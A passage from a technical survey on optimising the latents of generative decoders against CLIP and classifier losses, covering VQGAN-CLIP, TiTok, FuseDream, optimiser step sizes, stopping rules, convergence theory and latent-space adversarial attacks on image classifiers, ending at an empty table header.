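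*StressDream* (2026), which steers video models for testing robots, skips the chain. It multiplies the gradient at the generated sample by a constant $\beta$ and uses the result as if it were the gradient at the initial noise. This replaces $J^\top$ with $\beta$, so the image changes by $-\eta\beta J g$. The step lowers the loss only if $Jg$ points at least partly in the same direction as $g$. That is plausible when the layout of the output follows the layout of the noise, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

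Zhang and colleagues take the denoising network out of the gradient's path in another way, by treating its prediction at every step as a free variable. If $F$ is a weighted sum $\alpha_t y_t + \beta_t \epsilon_t$, the gradient for each prediction is the gradient at $y_0$ times a fixed number, $\beta_t\,\alpha_1 \cdots \alpha_{t-1}$. This was about ten times faster than backpropagating through the full chain. With the SDXL model, it also reached a higher score on the human-preference measure that both methods optimised (43.0 compared with 38.2). Because the network no longer influences the update, the program reruns the sampler after each one and pulls the early predictions back towards what the network would have predicted. Without this correction, the target score rose further but other measures of quality fell.

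Noise optimisation has the same kind of uneven gains as GANs. In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) added perturbations of equal size to SDXL's initial noise in eight frequency bands, from coarse patterns to fine ones. Averaged over 100 prompts, the effect on the output fell steadily as the patterns got finer. They argue that because natural images have most of their energy in coarse patterns, a well-trained denoiser keeps those and removes fine ones as noise. Yet they also say that gradient-based noise optimisation often raises its score through fine, barely visible artefacts. Both can be true because an optimiser that takes enough steps can overcome a low gain. Their method searches only the coarse part of the noise, without gradients.

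Even with a one-step generator, the noise can drift until it no longer resembles the noise the model was trained on. In *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, Hwang and Sung (2026) describe how the score then keeps rising while the image fills with artefacts. Earlier methods added a penalty for drifting. Hwang and Sung instead replace each gradient with the nearest vector that has the frequency content of random noise, and step in that direction. With the FLUX model, they reached a comparable aesthetic score in 30% of the time the best penalty-based method needed.

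*Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (Chang and Ye, 2026) controls the drift by updating the length of the noise vector separately from its direction. A random noise vector with $d$ entries nearly always has a length close to $\sqrt{d}$, and Chang and Ye found that images degraded rapidly once the length left that range. Their method estimates the direction of improvement by scoring randomly perturbed copies of the noise, so it also works when the score has no gradient. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) avoids the loop at generation time by training in advance to correct the noise, while keeping the generator frozen.

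### A quantised grid

Vector quantisation prevents one kind of drift because the decoder only receives vectors from the codebook. During optimisation, the program keeps a continuous vector for each code, decodes the nearest codebook entries, and updates the continuous vectors with the straight-through gradient.

Suppose a codebook has entries at 0 and 1, and the continuous value is 0.3, so the decoder receives 0. If each step adds 0.05, the first three steps change neither the image nor the gradient. On the fifth step the value reaches 0.55, the nearest entry becomes 1, and the image changes. The formula with $JJ^\top$ therefore describes the push on each code, but the image changes in jumps. A jump can be much larger than the small step for which the gradient was accurate, so it sometimes raises the loss.

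In VQGAN's grid each code mostly affects the area around its own position, so a change of pose requires many codes to change together. Crowson and colleagues use this locality for partial edits. To protect part of a picture, VQGAN-CLIP sets the gradient to zero for the codes in that part. The drawback is that each area can go its own way. Without any constraint on the latent, the outputs tended to have little structure, and augmentation still left patches of unwanted texture. A penalty on the size of the latent reduced this:

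$$\mathcal{L}_{CLIP} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^2$$

The second term pulls every latent number towards zero, and the CLIP loss does little to counteract this for numbers that hardly affect it. An earlier version of VQGAN-CLIP instead optimised a probability for every codebook entry at every grid position, which was slower and produced worse pictures.

In the group's evaluation, people rated how well pictures matched twelve prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6. The public versions of GLIDE, a diffusion model from OpenAI, averaged 3.3 with CLIP guidance and 2.3 without it, and minDALL-E, an open imitation of OpenAI's DALL-E, averaged 2.7. The competitors' pictures were the best of five attempts, while VQGAN-CLIP had only one. But the researchers chose the prompts themselves, and raters were told to put the match with the text above picture quality, which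 suits a method that optimises that match. The researchers also did not have access to the full versions of DALL-E and GLIDE. The result helps explain the method's popularity in 2021 and 2022, but is weak evidence of how it compares with image generators today.

### TiTok and the effect of compression

Lao Beyer and colleagues tested how much the form of the latent matters. They drew 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, as starting points. For each prompt, such as "a photo of a tiger", they picked one of the ten photographs with the highest CLIP similarity to the prompt, encoded the photograph with TiTok, and ran the loop with the straight-through estimator on the encoder's continuous outputs.

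They judged the resulting sets of 5,000 images mainly by FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares the statistics of image-classifier features between generated and real images. Lower values are better. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the set covers many classes. The first four rows of the table use TiTok versions with different numbers of codes and codebook sizes. The last three drop the quantiser, the discrete latent or the one-dimensional layout.

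| Latent | FID | Inception Score | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 codes, codebook of 4,096 | 15.1 | 160 | 0.39 | 2.53 |
| 64 codes, codebook of 4,096 | 16.3 | 135 | 0.40 | 2.77 |
| 64 codes, codebook of 8,192 | 18.6 | 106 | 0.40 | 2.07 |
| 128 codes, codebook of 8,192 | 22.3 | 92 | 0.42 | 2.39 |
| 32 codes, quantiser skipped in the loop | 17.1 | 127 | 0.43 | 3.05 |
| 32 continuous vectors (VAE) | 33.2 | 93 | 0.46 | 3.05 |
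| 2D VQGAN grid | 34.3 | 73 | 0.44 | 2.42 |

Among the quantised TiTok versions, FID gets worse as the latent grows from 384 bits in the first row to 1,664 in the fourth, but the encoder or decoder also differs in size in some of these comparisons. The cleanest comparison is between 64 and 128 codes with the larger codebook, where the network sizes are the same and FID rises from 18.6 to 22.3. Lao Beyer and colleagues got visually satisfactory results only from the 32-code version.

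Skipping the quantiser lets the optimiser give the same trained decoder vectors that aren't in the codebook. FID rises only from 15.1 to 17.1, although the Inception Score falls by a fifth. The tokenizer trained with continuous latents does much worse, with an FID of 33.2, even after a penalty on the latent is tuned for the best result. Quantising during the loop therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 15.1 and 33.2. Most of it must come from how the two tokenizers were trained, and a continuous latent can hold more than 12 bits of information per vector.

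The VQGAN grid is quantised and still has the worst FID, so a codebook alone isn't enough for a good FID. TiTok is a useful comparison because its decoder ends with the same VQGAN, trained a little further. The gradient passes back through this VQGAN and then through a transformer that builds the whole grid from 32 codes. Without that transformer, the optimiser can change each grid position separately, and the researchers found that the results tended to be spatially incoherent.

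Quantisation keeps each code valid but doesn't ensure that the codes fit together. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training*, point out that tokenizers learn to decode only clean codes from their own encoder. When they replaced some codes with near neighbours from the same codebook, a conventional tokenizer produced distorted images. A longer latent lets the optimiser reach more combinations of codes that the decoder never saw in training, which would explain why FID rises with the number of codes.

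CLIP similarity leads to the opposite conclusion, so the loss a decoder reaches is a poor basis for choosing one. The three latents at the bottom of the table all have higher CLIP scores than the 32 quantised codes. The highest score, 0.46, belongs to the continuous latent, whose FID is more than twice as bad as that of the codes. Even 0.39 is above the score of about 0.3 that real photographs usually get with well-matched captions.

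Lao Beyer and colleagues suggest that quantisation keeps the optimisation from behaving like an adversarial attack. If the other latents had fooled only CLIP, their SigLIP scores should have been lower. Instead, SigLIP was higher in two of the three cases, at 3.05 compared with 2.53, and only slightly lower for the VQGAN grid. The unedited starting photographs averaged −7.0, so by this measure all seven versions moved a long way towards their prompts. SigLIP may share some of CLIP's weaknesses, or the images may show the right subject but look unnatural or too much alike, which raises FID but has little effect on an image–text score. The averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they show that a good score from a second image–text model doesn't guarantee a natural picture.

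Strong compression helps because it leaves the optimiser few ways to raise the score except by making a picture like those in the decoder's training data. It also limits what the loop can make. These TiTok models were trained only on ImageNet, and prompts outside it, such as an astronaut riding a horse through a forest, can produce inaccurate pictures.

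## Step size, convergence and when to stop

The gradient gives a direction in which to move the latent, and the optimiser determines how far. If the steps are too small, the run ends before the picture has changed, and if they are too large, the latent can end up where the decoder no longer produces sensible images.

### Plain gradient descent and Adam

For plain gradient descent, the largest usable step size $\eta$ depends on how sharply the loss curves. Near a minimum at $z = 0$, the loss along one direction $z$ is approximately $\frac{1}{2}hz^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, and one step takes $z$ to $(1 - \eta h)z$. With $h = 10$, a step size of 0.1 lands on the minimum. A step size of 0.15 overshoots but still halves the distance to the minimum at each step. A step size of 0.25 multiplies that distance by 1.5 at each step, so the run diverges.

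When a decoder has uneven gains, the loss has a different curvature in each direction. For the two-pixel decoder with gains of 1 and 0.1, a loss of half the squared pixel error has curvatures equal to the squared gains, 1 and 0.01. A learning rate of 1 corrects the first pixel in one step but removes only 1% of the second pixel's error per step, so removing 90% of that error takes about 230 steps. Any rate above 2 makes the first pixel diverge. In BigGAN, the squared gains differ by a factor of more than a million, so no single rate suits every direction.

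For each latent number, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and another, $v$, of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \delta}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. VQGAN-CLIP and the TiTok loop both use $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. If the gradient stays constant, the fraction is 1 or −1, and every step has length $\eta$ however small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps switching sign, $m$ settles at about 5% of the gradient's size and the latent number hardly moves. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\hat v$ is close to a plain average over a whole 300-step run, so the steps get shorter if the gradient shrinks late in the run.

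Multiplying the loss by a constant has almost no effect under Adam, because the constant cancels in the fraction that determines the update. Under plain gradient descent, choosing between the spherical and the semantic loss is close to choosing a step size, so the choice matters even less under Adam.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) optimises the latent of a VAE to fool an image classifier. It reports that Adam was more effective than gradient descent with momentum, which averages past gradients but does not rescale them. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) uses Adam to optimise BigGAN's latent against a CLIP score, and compares it with BasinCMA, a search method that uses no gradients. Gradient-free methods are less likely to get stuck in a poor local optimum, but BasinCMA was about 20 times slower. After five minutes it had not produced a realistic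 pineapple or motorbike helmet, though after half an hour it produced images related to the prompts.

### Published settings

| Source | What the loop optimises | Optimiser | Rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowson and colleagues | VQGAN grid | Adam | 0.15 | 400 |
| Lao Beyer and colleagues | 32 TiTok codes | Adam | 0.1 | 300 to 400 |
| Liu and colleagues | BigGAN latent | Adam | 0.005 | 1,000 |
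| Shaar and colleagues | VAE latent, classifier loss | Adam | 0.1 | 150 |
| Fort and Whitaker | Pixels at many resolutions, no decoder | SGD | 0.2 | 100 |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is plain gradient descent using a partly random gradient, computed here from randomly shifted and noised copies of the image. Its rate of 0.2 can't be compared directly with Adam's 0.15, because Adam's rate is roughly the distance a latent number moves per step, while SGD's rate has to be multiplied by the gradient to give that distance. With a gradient of 0.01, SGD's rate of 0.2 moves a number by 0.002.

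Learning rates for the same optimiser aren't comparable either unless the latents have the same scale. Suppose we rewrite a decoder to produce the same images from latents ten times as large, $z' = 10z$. The gradient with respect to $z'$ is a tenth of the gradient with respect to $z$. To make the same change to the image, plain gradient descent has to move $z'$ ten times as far with a tenth of the gradient, so its learning rate must be 100 times larger. Adam's steps don't depend on the gradient's scale, so its learning rate needs to be only ten times larger.

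A learning rate is of little use to anyone repeating an experiment without the optimiser and the latent's scale. BigGAN's noise has a standard deviation of about 1, so a full Adam step of 0.005 is half a percent of that. When Lao Beyer and colleagues started the TiTok optimisation from random latents instead of a photograph, a standard deviation of 0.3 worked best among the three they tried, and a full step of 0.1 is a third of that. The TiTok rate is 20 times the BigGAN rate, but nearly 70 times as large relative to these starting values. Xi and Zhu give no step size for their attack.

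The number of steps is also a poor guide to running time. On a V100 GPU, VQGAN-CLIP took 188 seconds per image, or about 0.47 seconds per step, and the VAE attack took 38 seconds, or about 0.25 seconds per step. The TiTok loop took about 0.02 seconds per step, but it ran on a newer A100 and in half precision (16 bits per number). On an RTX 3090, FuseDream took 100 seconds to choose a starting point and 80 seconds to run its 1,000 steps. For comparison, Crowson and colleagues measured 16 seconds on a V100 for minDALL-E, which had needed 792 GPU-hours of training. VQGAN-CLIP needs no training beyond its two pretrained networks, so it uses less total GPU time until someone has made roughly 16,000 images.

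### A flat loss before anything has happened

Quantisation can make a run look finished when it has barely started. In the earlier example with codebook entries at 0 and 1, if the continuous latent starts at 0 and the straight-through gradient pushes it upwards with a constant strength of 0.02, the selected code stays the same until the latent crosses the boundary at 0.5.

Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the latent by 0.002 per step, so it needs about 250 steps to reach the boundary. Adam with the same learning rate moves it by 0.1 per step and reaches it in about 5. The image and the loss don't change until the latent reaches the boundary. A common rule in network training is to stop when the loss hasn't improved for, say, 50 steps. Here that rule would stop plain gradient descent with the latent at 0.1, a fifth of the way to the boundary, and the image unchanged.

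Two other signs show that the run has not converged. The gradient is still 0.02, whereas it would be close to zero at a smooth minimum, and the distance between the continuous latent and its codebook entry is still growing. Neither is a complete test. If code 1 is worse than code 0, the gradient may reverse after the switch. The latent can then hover around 0.5, where the image flickers between two versions and the gradient never reaches zero.

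A real latent has many codes, which reach their boundaries at different times, so the loss tends to fall in irregular jumps. Small timing differences can change the final image. Lao Beyer and colleagues noticed that tiny rounding differences between runs on the same GPU were enough to produce diverse images.

Noise in the gradient also slows Adam down. Suppose the gradient in the example has noise with standard deviation 0.2, ten times the signal. The noise enlarges $\hat v$, so average progress falls from 0.1 to about 0.01 per step, while the random part of a typical step is about 0.023. The latent then moves mostly at random, and many code changes have little to do with the text. Crowson and colleagues describe the CLIP gradient from a single image as quite noisy, which is why VQGAN-CLIP averages the loss over many randomly altered copies. Averaging over eight copies with independent noise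 would raise progress in the example to about 0.027 per step and leave the random part almost unchanged.

### Steps that go too far

The optimiser can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the region that the decoder's training covered. If Adam takes 300 full steps of 0.1 in the same direction, it moves a latent number by 30. For a GAN whose inputs came from a standard normal distribution, that is 30 standard deviations from the centre, where training did not determine what the image should look like. Liu and colleagues limit BigGAN's noise to values between −2 and 2, a common practice with that model.

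A quantiser keeps such values from reaching the decoder, but they can still slow the optimisation. In the two-code example, if the gradient pushes upwards for 50 Adam steps, the continuous latent reaches 5 while the decoder still receives 1. If the gradient later reverses, Adam needs at least 45 full steps to get back to the boundary, and the loss is again flat throughout.

A penalty on the latent's squared length, like VQGAN-CLIP's, helps in both cases. For a decoder with a standard normal prior, the squared length is proportional to the negative log-probability of the latent under that prior, as Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) point out in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*. The penalty therefore keeps the search among latents that the decoder could plausibly have received in training. Its weight needs tuning for each decoder. The best weights in that paper were 0.1 for a VAE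 that draws handwritten digits and 0.001 for a GAN that draws faces.

Shaar and colleagues limit unwanted detail in another way, by blurring the difference between the current latent and the original one every ten steps. Stronger blurring improves the image but weakens the attack.

### A dog that stayed a dog

In one FuseDream experiment, the starting latent produced a dog and the target was "A photo of a cat". The optimiser raised the CLIP score, but the image still showed the same dog with slightly different colours. The result behaved like an adversarial example, even though the optimiser was restricted to images BigGAN can generate.

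The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose first is to average the score over random alterations of the image:

$$s_{Aug}(t, x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\cos(e_{x'}, e_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a distribution over copies of $x$ with shifted colours, a different position or size, or a patch cut out. A pattern that exploits a quirk of CLIP has to work on most of these copies to score well, whereas a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after a small shift. Maximising this averaged score from the same starting image of a dog quickly produced a white cat, and raised the ordinary CLIP score by about as much as the first run had. The first run had not raised the averaged score by a similar amount, so only the averaged score distinguished the cat from the recoloured dog.

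Averaging doesn't remove poor local optima, so FuseDream also searches for a better place to start. It draws 10,000 random latents, scores the image from each, and keeps the best few, at most 15. It then writes the latent as a weighted mix of these and optimises the weights $w_i$ together with the latents $z_i$ themselves:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i z_i$$

The weights start at $1/k$. Mixing doesn't allow any latent that wasn't already available, but it changes the path. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to $z$, a small step of plain gradient descent on all the $w_i$ and $z_i$ changes the mix by approximately

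$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\left[\Big(\sum_i w_i^2\Big)\, g + \sum_i (z_i \cdot g)\, z_i\right]$$

The first term is ordinary gradient descent with a smaller learning rate. The second adds movement along the starting latents, in proportion to their squared lengths. A standard normal vector with 100 entries has a squared length of about 100, so this term can move the latent a long way towards or away from a whole starting image. Adam changes the proportions but keeps the extra directions.

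On 30,000 COCO captions, the full FuseDream method with five starting latents had an FID of 21.2, better than the 66.5 for BigSleep, which uses the same generator. The group also measured how often a model could pick out an image's own caption from 100 candidates. When the model was CLIP, FuseDream scored 96.4% and BigSleep 91.9%, both above the 82.8% for real photographs. With a separate retrieval model, FuseDream scored 65.6%, slightly below the 68.6% for real photographs, and BigSleep scored only 28.8%.

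### Small changes to the TiTok loop

Lao Beyer and colleagues tested similar measures on the 32-code TiTok decoder. In the table below, each change marked with a plus is added to the ones above it. All but two versions ran for 300 steps.

| Version | SigLIP | CLIP | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified loop | 1.81 | 0.39 | 140 | 14.8 |
| + random crops | 2.55 | 0.40 | 157 | 15.3 |
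| + averaged latents | 2.53 | 0.39 | 160 | 15.1 |
| Same, 200 steps | 1.93 | 0.38 | 149 | 15.2 |
| Same, 400 steps | 2.88 | 0.40 | 169 | 15.3 |
| + noise | 2.46 | 0.39 | 165 | 14.5 |
| + penalty on the latent | 2.07 | 0.38 | 182 | 14.6 |

At each step, the program takes eight random crops, each covering 75% of the image, and averages the CLIP loss over them. This raised the SigLIP score more than any other change to the method. FID got slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to less diverse images.

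Averaging the latents changes only the loop's output. The program decodes a running average of all the latents instead of the last one, with a decay factor of 0.98, so a latent's weight halves about every 34 steps. This smooths out codes that are still switching back and forth at the end, but the gain was small.

The noise goes into the latent at the start of each step, and its variance falls from 0.3 to zero over the first 200 steps. In the two-code example, the first step's noise alone would have about an 18% chance of pushing a latent at 0 past the boundary, so noise can end a plateau that the gradient would take a long time to cross. In the TiTok experiment, it lowered FID from 15.1 to 14.5 with 5,000 images and from 8.6 to 8.2 with 50,000. The penalty on the latent made the pictures easier to classify, raising the Inception Score from 165 to 182, but they matched their prompts slightly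 less well, with SigLIP falling from 2.46 to 2.07.

All seven FID values are between 14.5 and 15.3, so these adjustments matter little for realism. The choice of starting image matters far more. With a pool of 2,000 photographs, starting from one of the 1% that best matched the prompt instead of a random one improved the FID from 20.7 to 14.6 and the SigLIP score from −0.3 to 2.6. FuseDream's search through 10,000 latents serves the same purpose when there are no photographs to choose from.

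### Why a rising score is no stopping rule

The TiTok loop's CLIP score, SigLIP score and Inception Score all kept rising between 200 and 400 steps, while FID was lowest at 300. The FID differences are tiny, but the researchers also tested a wider range of step counts and found that FID and the Inception Score are best at different points. Those points vary between tokenizers, and the more compressed ones need more steps. When comparing tokenizers, the researchers therefore used the number of steps that gave each one its best FID. This requires thousands of images, because FID measures a whole set and can't be used to decide when to stop optimising a single image.

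Running the optimisation longer also moves the picture further from its starting point. Turning a cat into a lighthouse takes more steps than changing the background behind the cat. Lao Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the number of steps case by case. They suggest that a program could decide when to stop by monitoring the loss and how it changes, but leave this to future work.

The loss alone would be a poor basis for deciding when to stop. It can stay flat before the image starts to change, and it can keep falling after the image has stopped improving. The dog that stayed a dog is the extreme case, because its score rose from the beginning although the image never improved. In the classifier attack by Shaar and colleagues, going from 50 to 200 steps steadily raised the success rate but also degraded the image, so when to stop depends on how much degradation the attacker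 will accept.

A more reliable rule would use a measurement that the optimiser isn't directly maximising. The program could decode the latent every 20 steps, score the image with a second model such as SigLIP, and keep the version with the highest score. This would reject a picture that fools only CLIP, but it wouldn't guarantee a natural picture, since the SigLIP score was also rising at 400 steps. For a quantised latent, the program should also count how many codes have changed recently before treating a flat loss as convergence.

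### What theory guarantees

Some mathematical results cover gradient descent through a frozen decoder, but for a different loss. Compressed sensing aims to recover an image $x^*$ from a small number of measurements $y = Ax^* + \text{noise}$, where the matrix $A$ is known. Bora and colleagues do this by optimising the latent $z$ of a decoder $G$ to minimise $\|AG(z) - y\|^2$, which is the same loop with a reconstruction loss in place of CLIP similarity. Their method needed 5 to 10 times fewer measurements than Lasso, a standard method, for the same accuracy.

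Their theorem applies to a decoder with $d$ layers of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Let $k$ be the number of latent numbers and $n$ the number of pixels. If $A$ is random and has on the order of $kd\log n$ rows, then with high probability

$$\|G(\hat z) - x^*\| \le 6 \min_{z}\|G(z) - x^*\| + 3\,\|\text{noise}\| + 2\epsilon$$

The first term depends on how well the decoder can draw the true image. The last term, $\epsilon$, is the amount by which $\|y - AG(\hat z)\|$ exceeds the smallest value any latent could reach. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will make $\epsilon$ small. Scarlett, Heckel and colleagues (2022) write in *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* that the exact minimisation behind such results may be impractical. In the experiments, however, $\epsilon$ did seem to approach zero. One can check this after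 a run by computing the remaining error $\|y - AG(\hat z)\|$, which is at least as large as $\epsilon$ because the smallest possible value can't be negative.

*Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk* (Hand and Voroninski, 2017) studies whether gradient descent can get stuck. It assumes a ReLU decoder with random weights in which every layer is sufficiently wider than the one before. With high probability, the reconstruction loss then has a downhill direction everywhere except near two points, the correct latent and a negative multiple of it. The paper does not prove that any particular algorithm reaches the correct latent.

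Huang, Hand and colleagues (2018) supplied the algorithm in *A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors*. Before each step, it flips the sign of the whole latent if that would lower the loss, which keeps the run away from the false point. They prove that the latent gets close to the correct one within a bounded number of steps, after which the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per step, down to the level of the noise. The step size in the theorem is proportional to $2^d/d^2$. The factor $2^d$ comes from how they scaled the random weights, and a different scaling would remove it, so even in the theory a step size is meaningful only relative to the decoder's scale.

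The proof's conditions are far from practical. One requires a tolerance below a constant divided by $d^{90}$, and the factor by which each layer must be wider than the last grows with the inverse square of that tolerance. For two layers, ignoring the unspecified constants, that factor is more than $10^{54}$. The algorithm worked in the group's own experiments with layers of only 250 and 600 units, so the conditions are much stricter than it needs in practice.

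Later work weakened some of these assumptions. *Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors* (2020) reduced the required growth in width to a constant factor. *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (2022) studies networks with layers narrower than the ones before, which practical decoders often have. *Provable Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors via Langevin Dynamics* (2021) proves convergence in finite time for a method that adds random noise to every gradient step. This resembles the noise in the TiTok loop, but the guarantee doesn't apply to a quantised decoder with a CLIP loss.

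Other proofs need weaker assumptions about the decoder but give weaker guarantees. *DiLO* (2026), which optimises a diffusion model's latent to solve inverse problems, shows that with a fixed step size of at most $1/L$, where $L$ bounds the curvature, the gradient its method follows tends to zero. The run could still end at a poor local minimum or a saddle point. The proof covers only plain gradient descent, but the experiments used Adam and a variant of it. The proof also requires a smooth loss, so it doesn't apply when a quantiser makes the loss jump.

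Even with a reconstruction loss, the latent gradient can be zero while the image is still wrong. *Hybrid-Domain Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems via Latent Flow Matching* (2026) uses a latent with one number for every 48 in the image, so most possible pixel errors contribute nothing to the latent gradient. The method corrects those errors directly in the pixels. When Lao Beyer and colleagues used a reconstruction loss with TiTok to fill in missing parts of photographs, the results tended to be blurry. The optimisation loop needed added noise, a penalty on the latent, and regular resets that pasted the known pixels back into the image and re-encoded it.

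None of these guarantees extends to a CLIP loss. The proofs rely on measurements that keep different images apart. Bora's group requires, for any two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ that the decoder can produce,

$$\|A(x_1 - x_2)\| \ge \gamma\,\|x_1 - x_2\| - \delta$$

for some positive $\gamma$ and a small $\delta$. Two clearly different images must therefore give clearly different measurements, and a small remaining error means that the image is close to the true one. CLIP's training has nearly the opposite effect. It moves different photographs of tigers towards the same text, so a good score leaves open which image produced it, and some of the candidates don't look like tigers at all.

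The semantic loss also has no known best value to compare with. A reconstruction loss can't go below zero, so the remaining error works as a check. The semantic loss can't go below zero either, but well-matched photographs only get down to about 0.7, so a remaining loss of 0.6 could mean an excellent picture or one that exploits CLIP's mistakes. A proof that gradient descent finds the global minimum wouldn't settle this, because the picture with the lowest loss may be one that exploits those mistakes.

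## Optimising latents compared with optimising pixels

A standard pixel-space attack deceives a model, for example by changing a photograph of a cat too slightly for a person to notice but enough that a classifier mislabels it. A successful run of the CLIP loop deceives a person instead. If the decoder's output shows a tiger, CLIP's high score for "a photo of a tiger" is correct, but a viewer who believes that a camera recorded the tiger is mistaken.

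Some runs on latents fall between these two outcomes. The score rises but the viewer still sees the original subject, as with the FuseDream dog that stayed a dog when the target was a cat. A person therefore has to look at the picture to tell who is deceived, because knowing whether the attacker optimised pixels or latents is not enough.

### On and off the image manifold

Realistic images occupy only a thin, curved region of pixel space, called the image manifold. Nearly all random pixel values look like television static. On one account, adversarial examples lie just off the manifold, where a classifier trained only on photographs has not learned the right answer. If that were the whole explanation, an attacker searching a decoder's latents would rarely find adversarial examples, because a good decoder only produces images on or near the manifold.

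Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained a GAN whose generator takes a class label as well as noise. They then fixed the label and searched for noise that produced images another classifier got wrong. Their loss had three terms. One pushed the attacked classifier towards a wrong label, one kept the noise close to its random starting point, and one pushed the GAN's own classifier to keep recognising the intended class. Human raters mostly still saw that class. The images also got past classifiers with adversarial training or certified defences, because those defences only cover small changes to a given photograph and these images didn't start from one.

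Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared ordinary adversarial examples with on-manifold ones. If a decoder $G$ covers the manifold, an on-manifold adversarial example is an image $G(z + \zeta)$, with a small change $\zeta$ to the latent, that keeps its true class but is misclassified. They used synthetic letters, whose manifold they knew exactly, and real images, whose manifold they had to approximate by learning. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold, but on-manifold ones also existed. Stutz et al. argue that on-manifold examples are simply mistakes on plausible images, like a classifier's test-set mistakes. Training on on-manifold examples improved accuracy on ordinary test images.

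When a run raises the CLIP score without changing the subject, CLIP may therefore be scoring a natural image wrongly, or the decoder may have left the manifold, since real decoders can also produce distorted pictures. The FuseDream dog looks more like the first case, because the picture still showed an ordinary dog. A better scorer might prevent that, but a tighter decoder wouldn't. A convincing tiger is not an adversarial example under either definition, because the true class has changed and CLIP's output has changed with it.

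### The same CLIP loss on pixels and on codes

Lao Beyer and colleagues used a CLIP loss to optimise both pixels and TiTok's 32 codes. They drew 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and assigned them to prompts at random, so a run towards "a photo of a tiger" might start from a photograph of a teapot. The first row of the table gives the scores of the starting photographs, after TiTok has encoded and decoded them.

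| | CLIP | SigLIP | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting photographs | 0.12 | −16.2 | 293 | 25.2 |
| After optimising pixels | 0.59 | −14.4 | 2 | 262 |
| After optimising codes | 0.36 | −0.3 | 75 | 20.7 |

Optimising pixels gives a far higher CLIP score than optimising latents, about twice that of a well-matched photograph. But the optimiser was maximising that score and did not use SigLIP. A picture of a tiger should raise both models' scores, but there is no particular reason to expect a pattern that exploits a quirk in CLIP's weights to raise SigLIP's.

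The SigLIP scores are too far outside the range from −1 to 1 to be cosines. They are probably the model's logits, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability that an image and a text belong together. If so, optimising pixels raised the probability from about 1 in 11 million to 1 in 1.8 million, and optimising codes raised it to 43%. For each unit of CLIP gain, the SigLIP score rose about 17 times as much when the optimiser changed codes as when it changed pixels.

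Random starting photographs are a hard test for the codes, and the group calls these results poor. The Inception Score fell from 293 to 75, so many of the pictures were not clearly of any one class. FID still improved slightly, probably because 5,000 images made from only 2,000 photographs contain many repeats, and FID penalises a lack of variety. A better starting point helps a great deal. When the group started each run from the best-matching photograph in a pool of 1,000, the average CLIP score was 0.31 before optimisation. Optimising the codes raised it only to 0.40, but the SigLIP score rose from −1.3 to 3.5, or from 21% to 97% if the scores are logits.

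The pixel run was a control to check that SigLIP would not reward an image that fools CLIP, and SigLIP did not. The resulting images had an FID of 262 and an Inception Score of 2, and no longer resembled photographs. The run therefore also differs from the standard attack, in which a person still sees the original image. The comparison shows that optimising unconstrained pixels is a bad way to make an image of a tiger. It doesn't show whether a decoder is the only remedy, because the researchers didn't try a pixel method with some other constraint.

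### A latent attack that fools classifiers

The Latent Transfer Attack, which Shaar and colleagues published in March 2026, optimises a decoder's latent for the purpose of an ordinary pixel-space attack. It has no CLIP loss and no target sentence. It encodes a photograph $x$ with the VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion, then changes the latent $z$ until a classifier $f$ no longer gives the correct label $y$. With $D$ for the decoder and $n$ for the number of pixel values, the loss is

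$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\ell\big(f(t(D(z))),\, y\big)\right] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\left(|D(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon,\; 0\right)$$

The first term is the classifier's cross-entropy $\ell$, averaged over four random transformations $t$ that resize and crop the decoded image. The minus sign means that lowering the loss makes the classifier more wrong. The second term penalises pixel changes beyond $\epsilon = 16/255$, with weight $\lambda = 10$. The loss doesn't target a particular wrong label, so it doesn't push the picture towards showing a different object.

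The group made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs against one classifier and tested them on that classifier and eight others. Five of the nine are convolutional networks and four are based on transformers. The group compared the results with seven recent attacks, six of which optimise pixels. The table gives the share of images that each classifier got wrong, with the best rival attack's average after the slash. The last two columns give the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) for the latent attack and the six pixel attacks. A higher PSNR means the image is closer to the original photograph.

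| Attacked network | All nine | Four transformers | PSNR, latent | PSNR, pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
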